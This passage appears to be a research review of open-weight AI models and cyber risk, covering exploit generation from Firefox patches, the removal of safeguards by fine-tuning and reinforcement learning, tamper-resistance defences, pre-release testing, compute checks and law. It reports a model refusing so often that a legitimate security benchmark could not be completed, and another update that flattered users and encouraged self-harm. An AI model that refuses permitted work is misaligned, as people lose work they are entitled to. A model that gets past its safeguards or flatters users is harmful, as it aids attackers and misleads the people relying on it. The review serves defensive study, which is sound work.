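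AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. The gap doesn't directly measure marginal risk, because an open model six months behind the best closed model may still be a large step up for attackers who can't use the closed one. Anthropic, for example, initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders.

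### Working Firefox exploits for about $1,000

Epoch's experiment with GLM-5.3 is an example of such a step. Mozilla publishes the source code of security fixes before the repaired version of Firefox reaches users. Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs, then attack people still running the old version. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether an open model could do this work by itself.

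KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack was a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. The model received simple tools, the information that was public on the day of each release, and one opening instruction, then worked without further help. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

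Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker who had to repeat all of that to get the same six exploits would spend at least $17,000 on each. Once the preparation was complete, a further exploit would cost closer to $1,000. The researchers also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and none succeeded.

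Ament and colleagues seem to have used the model without any training beyond Z.AI's own. They describe no fine-tuning, and they used the model through hosting companies, including Z.AI, so the experiment is not an example of attackers using RLVR. They presented the task as a security exercise and met no refusals. The experiment shows that attackers may not need to use RLVR themselves, because Z.AI had already trained the model on security tasks before publishing it.

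It's less clear how much of this result counts as marginal risk. Months earlier, Anthropic had Mythos Preview study 18 Firefox fixes, and the model built eight working exploits. Anthropic's public models could also build some when the company turned off their safeguards. The capability wasn't new, but most attackers couldn't freely use those versions. To measure what GLM-5.3 added for those attackers, someone would have to run the same test on GLM-5.2 and on closed models with their safeguards on. The large difference between GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.3 in *ExploitGym* suggests that the older open models would have done much worse.

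Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors, though it acknowledges that defenders can benefit too. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of cases but never got past those on Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models in competition with Z.AI, and Uren's hacker had little trouble with an earlier Claude model. If the safeguards on current closed models are as strong as Anthropic's tests suggest, attackers have fewer alternatives to GLM-5.3, and its release adds more to the risk.

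### How long would a specialist stay ahead?

If better open models keep appearing, an attacker's specialist model has a limited useful life. Lyptus Research measures hacking ability by how long the tasks that a model can complete would take a human expert. It found that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If open models continue at that pace, a rough estimate of a specialist's lead is:

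months of lead = 5.7 × log₂(improvement from training) − months spent on training

Here an improvement of 2 means that training doubles the length of the tasks the model can complete, and log₂ counts the number of doublings. For a project that takes three months, like Avery's:

| Improvement from training | Months until general open models catch up, from the start of the project | Months of lead once the specialist is ready |
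|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 times | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 times | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| 8 times | 17.1 | 14.1 |

A modest improvement is hardly worth three months of work. New models arrive at irregular intervals, so the attacker's actual lead could be shorter or longer. If an attacker had started training GLM-5.2 on the day of its release, 16 June, and had doubled its exploitation scores by mid-September, the result would still have been slightly worse than GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August.

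An attacker can also get more from an existing model without training it, by letting it use more tokens. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

The estimate is least reliable for very narrow tasks. General models may get better at long hacking exercises without improving much at evading one security product, so a specialist model like Avery's could keep its lead for longer, unless an update to the product made the model useless first. A specialist can also still be worth using after a larger model has overtaken it, because it's small and cheap to run.

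The verifier and the training tasks probably stay useful longer than the model. An attacker who has built them can reuse them on each new open model, and the second round should take much less than three months. A stronger general model would then give the attacker a better starting point without making the earlier work worthless.

### When small additions become a large risk

A series of releases can become dangerous even if each adds very little risk. Wallace and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, and Tse and colleagues make the same point.

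Suppose that, on the invented scale used earlier, the best open model scores 48 and a score of 60 would make serious attacks much easier. Each new release scores two points more than the last, and developers accept any increase of up to three points. Every release follows this rule, but the sixth reaches 60 and the tenth reaches 68.

Holding back one release achieves little if someone else would have published a similar model anyway, which may be true. But when every developer reasons this way, each can treat its own contribution to the risk as close to zero while the total risk keeps rising. The argument is also weaker for the company in the lead, because its competitors may need months to catch up, and defenders could use that time.

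Comparing open models with the closed frontier doesn't solve the problem either. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below. As closed models improve, an open model with the same dangerous skills could qualify for the lighter checks. A better closed model doesn't by itself fix vulnerable software, so this would make sense only if defences had improved by the same amount.

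Both groups therefore want developers to also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues would set the limit according to what a model can do, who might use it and where, and how well society can withstand the harm. They also advise periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release. However, a fixed limit could block a release that adds almost no risk beyond that of models people already have.

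### What open weights offer in return

Kapoor and colleagues state that their method for assessing marginal risk can't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, or estimate what people would lose if a developer kept the model closed.

Open weights have substantial benefits. A hospital or a security team can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to another company. Developers can adapt it to a language or profession that large companies neglect, and the original developer can't withdraw the model or change how it behaves. Open weights also give smaller companies an alternative to a few dominant suppliers, although Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they do much to reduce concentration in the AI chip market.

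Open weights also help researchers. Some studies of how models work internally require access to the weights, and outsiders who have them can check a developer's claims more thoroughly. Most of the experiments with small hacking models depended on open weights, so without them the public would know much less about this risk. But for some questions, such as where a model's biases come from, researchers usually need the training data too.

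The central security argument for releasing weights is that defenders need good tools more than attackers do. Z.AI made this case when it launched GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, it argued that advanced tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, which closed-model companies may leave out of their restricted programmes. Critics replied that safeguards are harder to enforce once anyone can download and change a model.

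Restricted access can help defenders too. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Anthropic's programme used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had access to similar models. The case for open weights is strongest for defenders outside such programmes.

The benefits of a new release, like its risks, should be compared with what earlier open models already made possible. If a small security team or an attacker could do nearly the same work with last month's open model, the new release adds little for either. GLM-5.3 seems to have added a lot for both. In Epoch's experiment, its attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a flaw that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release.

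## What could prevent it or limit the harm?

Most defences for open-weight models try to keep a model refusing harmful requests after someone has trained it further. An attacker who trains a model against a verifier may use only tasks that the model wouldn't refuse, such as the hacking exercises in OpenAI's study. A defence could therefore preserve refusals perfectly without stopping the attacker from making the model more capable.

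### Defences built to preserve refusals

Even refusals are hard to protect. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. It counted tampering as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test, because attackers have little use for a compliant model that has lost its abilities.

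After tampering, all 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74, including the five with special defences. The most effective defence lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general-knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, though early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

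*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) found that such defences mostly delay an attacker. It tested six defences on four models, and in all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end of training than at release, although one defence held up well on one model. The developer has to finalise the defence before publishing the weights, and the attacker then decides how much training to do.

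Neither study used reinforcement learning or checked whether the harmful answers would work in practice. The studies are relevant mainly because some attackers would need to remove a model's refusals before starting capability training, and removing them seems fairly easy.

### Making reinforcement learning stall

*TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence designed specifically against harmful reinforcement learning. The defence makes a model's answers less varied, because the model learns nothing from attempts that all earn the same reward.

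Feng and colleagues measure this variety by the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next word fragment, and Σ means adding up the results for all the fragments. If a model gives two options equal chances, the entropy is 1 bit (using logarithms to base 2). If it gives one option a 99% chance and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Suppose this choice alone decides whether an attempt earns a reward. With equal chances, eight attempts would all make the same choice less than 1% of the time. At 99%, all eight would match about 92% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from most groups of attempts.

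The paper also proves, under some assumptions, a limit on how much the model can change in one update:

size of update ≤ C × √(average entropy)

C is a constant. The limit is zero when the entropy is zero, but reducing the entropy to a hundredth of its value reduces the limit only to a tenth.

TokenBuncher trains a model to respond to harmful requests with almost no variation. It also adds random noise to the unlikely alternatives, so training that pushes the model away from its refusals tends to produce nonsense.

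Feng and colleagues tested this on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using four reinforcement learning methods. After the attack, the unprotected models gave harmful answers to between 68% and 86% of requests in a standard test. The protected models did so less than 2% of the time, and their general abilities barely changed. A protected model with 14 billion parameters did equally well. A protected reasoning model gave harmful answers about 12% of the time both before and after the attack, while the attacked unprotected version did so 70% of the time.

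These are very good results for refusals, but the reward came from a model that judged how harmful an answer sounded, so the attack was a form of refusal removal. Feng and colleagues also report that the attack raised an unprotected model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects from 15% to 65%, which they treat as a gain in harmful capability. However, they had rewritten the questions to sound malicious, and the original score was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that the original model was refusing many of the questions, so much of the increase probably came from removing refusals.

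The defence also leaves harmless training alone by design. A protected model learned school mathematics through reinforcement learning about as well as an unprotected one. This helps ordinary users but is also the defence's most important gap, because many security exercises look like ordinary programming. A protected model would probably learn them normally unless the developer had treated them as harmful, and doing that could stop defenders from training the model on them too. Feng and colleagues didn't test this.

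The defence was weaker against requests very different from those the developer had prepared for, and harmful answers rose to about 14%. Adding some of these requests to the defence brought the figure below 1%, but a developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Feng and colleagues warn that the method is no "silver bullet".

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Another approach is to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. One version of their filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main collection. Another version also used a small classifier on part of the training data to keep harmless documents that would otherwise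 have been removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

The filtered models did much worse on the biology questions, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand.

The resistance looks less impressive when measured by the cost of an attack. Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, which would cost about $230 at the late-November price. The training text was much more expensive, since the dataset and its accompanying tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think that good training data may become the attacker's main obstacle.

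RLVR weakens that argument, because an attacker with a good verifier may not need much training text. This is a more serious problem in hacking than in biology, where good verifiers are scarce.

Missing knowledge could still block trial and error if it kept the model from succeeding even once. If filtering lowered a model's success rate on a task from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the share of 16-attempt groups with at least one success would fall from 15% to 0.16%. The attacker would then need almost 100 times as many attempts to get the same number of useful groups. Trial and error is also a poor way to recover facts, because a model can't easily reason its way to an arbitrary name or number, and a failed check doesn't reveal the right one.

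But a model can often work out a procedure from general skills. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that many attacks depend on reasoning about a system rather than on memorised exploits, so removing exploits from the training data leaves that reasoning ability intact. A model can also look up what it doesn't know. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer, and none of the defences tested withstood further training combined with such passages.

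Most frontier developers already use a basic form of data filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering has been the preferred safeguard for biological models. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed, partly because filtering seemed to achieve little for gpt-oss. It considers it unresolved whether filtering can limit harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive security.

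A newer method strengthens filtering by repeatedly training the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed text while it learns from everything else. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this with medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. The smallest model trained this way needed three times as much fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone to recover its ability to predict medical text, and the largest, with about 1 billion parameters, needed 20 times as much. The increase with model size is encouraging, but 20 times as much was still only 2.09 million tokens, which would cost less than a dollar at the hosted price of $0.44 per million tokens for a larger model.

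The five experiments differed in what they tried to protect and how the researchers attacked it:

| Study | What the defence protected | How the researchers attacked it | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Refusals | Nine methods, none of them reinforcement learning | 70 billion, in early tests |
| Zloczower and colleagues | Refusals | Supervised fine-tuning | About 8 billion |
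| Feng and colleagues | Refusals | Reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful-sounding text | 14 billion |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Ignorance of some biology | Mainly further training on biology text | 6.9 billion |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Ignorance of medicine | Further training on medical text | About 1 billion |

None of these papers tested training against a verifier for a harmful task, so the effect on that threat has to be inferred. Filtering will probably help most in biology, where RLVR is already least practical, and least in hacking, where RLVR is most practical.

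### Testing before release

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful training difficult. Before deciding whether to publish a model, a developer can measure how difficult it is by trying to train the model to be harmful.

The result means little without the attacker's budget. A fuller test than OpenAI's would specify the attacker's expert time and available tasks and verifiers, as well as the computing budget, and report results at several levels. These would range from a small budget and one narrow task, representing someone like Avery, to a large budget and many tasks, representing a state.

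The main difficulty would be choosing which tasks to test. Repeating Avery's project for ten narrow tasks would cost only about $13,500 in computing, but at Avery's pace it would take 30 months of specialist work. A developer with a large team could move faster, but couldn't test every task an attacker might think of.

Outside reviewers can help choose the tasks and check that the developer made a serious attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names audits with full access to the model and filtering of the training data as the two most important measures. Reviewers need enough time and computing power to train the model themselves, or they can only comment on the developer's attempt, as METR did with OpenAI's.

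A developer can also release a model in stages, first as a hosted service and later as weights. This leaves time to find and fix problems. Casper and colleagues point out that in April 2025 OpenAI was able to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

Staged release is less effective at revealing capability training. While the model is only hosted, the developer can see what people ask it, but an attacker who wants to train it will wait for the weights. The main benefit against this threat is the delay, which gives defenders time to use the model first. Withholding the weights altogether gives stronger protection, at least until another developer publishes a similar model.

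All these measures depend on developers being willing to use them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Z.AI had published no safety framework for that model, though it has since helped to write one.

### Checks on those who provide the training

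If an attacker rents processors, the rental company could ask who they are and what they're doing. The UK AI Security Institute recommends similar customer checks for people who use AI models.

Such checks would work best against large projects. A $1 million training run on 256 H200s would use about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 270 times the 552 that Avery used. A provider could reasonably investigate every new customer who wants that much. If it investigated everyone who used 552 GPU-hours, it would have to question many students, researchers and small companies, most of whom would be doing nothing wrong. Identity checks may also deter some criminals and help the police later, but they don't reveal what a customer is using the processors to compute.

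A company that offers hosted fine-tuning can see more because the training passes through its system. Even if the customer runs the verifier elsewhere, the company may still see the tasks, the model's attempts and the scores. Thousands of attempts at writing malware should be fairly easy to recognise. Security exercises are harder to judge because honest customers train on them too. Hosted services can also update defences such as TokenBuncher whenever they find a weakness. But Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can design training data to get past a service's moderation.

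Neither kind of check applies to someone who owns the hardware, because they don't need a provider's permission. Muzsai and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a single processor, so the checks are weakest for small specialist models, which lone attackers are most likely to be able to afford. An organised group trying to train a large model would find the checks harder to avoid.

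### Limiting the verifier and protecting the target

A security vendor that controls the verifier may be able to slow training by limiting tests. If the vendor allowed 100 tests of new files a day, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would need about ten days to succeed once.

Vendors could look for customers whose product keeps examining slightly different versions of the same unusual file. This would be more practical than a simple limit for large customers, whose computers encounter many new files every day. Vendors could also check the identity of new buyers more carefully. These measures help only if the vendor can see the tests, and an attacker might instead use one of the criminal testing services that police have been closing. Neither measure helps against exploits, which attackers can test in private.

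Faster patching helps defend against exploits, whether the attacker used a model they trained themselves, a closed model or no AI. Even the fastest attack in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment would have come too late if every user had received the repaired version within 12 hours of the fix becoming public.

Many organisations can't move that quickly. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web. Organisations that can't update promptly need other protection, such as keeping vulnerable machines off the internet and limiting what an intruder can reach from one of them. Patching also can't fix a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

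### Training models for defence

Defenders also have checkable tasks. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) used RLVR to train open-weight models for threat intelligence, the work of turning reports about attacks into standard records that security teams can share. A typical task is to read a description of a software flaw and give the standard label for that kind of weakness. Experts have already labelled many flaws, so a computer can check the model's answers against theirs.

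The researchers trained four models on 16 kinds of task and evaluated them on 12 benchmarks. On average, the trained models scored 15.8 percentage points higher than the originals. Ordinary RLVR produced 11.5 of those points. The rest came from an extra training method for questions where none of the model's attempts was fully correct. The researchers showed the model the correct label, asked it to explain why the label was right, and trained it on the good explanations. With this method, the model doesn't have to succeed on its own before it can learn, but the trainer must already have the answer. An attacker who has only a verifier couldn't use it in the same way.

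Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to train models to attack. They argue that a shortage of skilled people has limited sophisticated attacks until now, because it was rarely worth spending months on a minor target. AI agents can try thousands of targets cheaply, so they can be profitable even if few attacks succeed. Since attackers can remove the safeguards from open models, Zhuo and colleagues think defenders need to find out what such agents can do before criminals use them.

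One recommendation is to train an agent with reinforcement learning in simulated networks. Its developers would keep it inside isolated, closely monitored networks and decide who could use each version based on how dangerous it was. They would use its discoveries to produce patches and to train separate models that only defend, and they would release only those defensive models.

A drawback of Zhuo and colleagues' plan is that someone would have to build the dangerous model. A thief could copy its weights, and published training methods or tasks could help attackers build their own. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that it would be very hard to ensure that only responsible researchers used such a model. Their plan also relies on restricted access, although they argue elsewhere that models with restricted access can leak or be independently recreated.

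The plan makes most sense for tasks attackers can already train models to do, such as exploiting known kinds of flaws, because an offensive model might then reveal weaknesses without adding much to what attackers can do. It would be much harder to justify for a skill that no existing model has, particularly if defenders couldn't fix the weaknesses quickly. A team that only needs to sort reports or write patches can train a model directly for that work, as Alam and colleagues did.

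### What the law covers

Breaking into other people's computers is already a crime in the EU and the US, whichever tools the attacker uses. Newer AI rules mostly apply to companies that develop models and barely cover someone who privately trains a downloaded one.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some documentation duties, but not if their model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A model with 7 billion parameters would normally be far below that threshold. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must assess and reduce serious risks, and their evaluations must include adversarial testing. The Act doesn't specify whether this testing must include training the model towards harm, as OpenAI did.

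Someone who modifies a model can also acquire duties under the Act. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that this should generally apply when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. An attacker's modification would rarely come close to that threshold. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, roughly 600 times less than the threshold. The rule identifies companies that have substantially rebuilt a model, but the amount of computing is a poor guide to how dangerous a small modification is.

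In the US, a voluntary White House framework provides for reviews of certain closed frontier models for hacking risks, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't seem to cover open models so far. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does not exempt open models. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total.

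These laws could lead developers to test their models more thoroughly before release. But they would have little direct effect on a criminal using a small model, who is already planning to break more serious laws.

### The case against restricting releases

A restriction on new releases wouldn't remove models people have already downloaded, or bind developers in other countries. If American and European companies stopped publishing strong models while Chinese companies continued, attackers would use the Chinese ones, and Western defenders might come to depend on them too.

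Keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A universal jailbreak is a way to get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. The models' developers can at least fix these weaknesses for everyone who uses them.

Strong safeguards can also hinder legitimate security work. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete its hacking benchmark. Defenders with an open model don't face those refusals. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos considers that overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

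Both arguments have some force, but they apply to different models. Restricting small models would greatly harm research and ordinary business, and attackers already have plenty of them. The case for delaying or withholding a release is much stronger when tests show that a new model, after affordable training, can do serious harm that existing models can't. Until more developers run such tests, they will often have to decide without knowing whether their model adds that risk.
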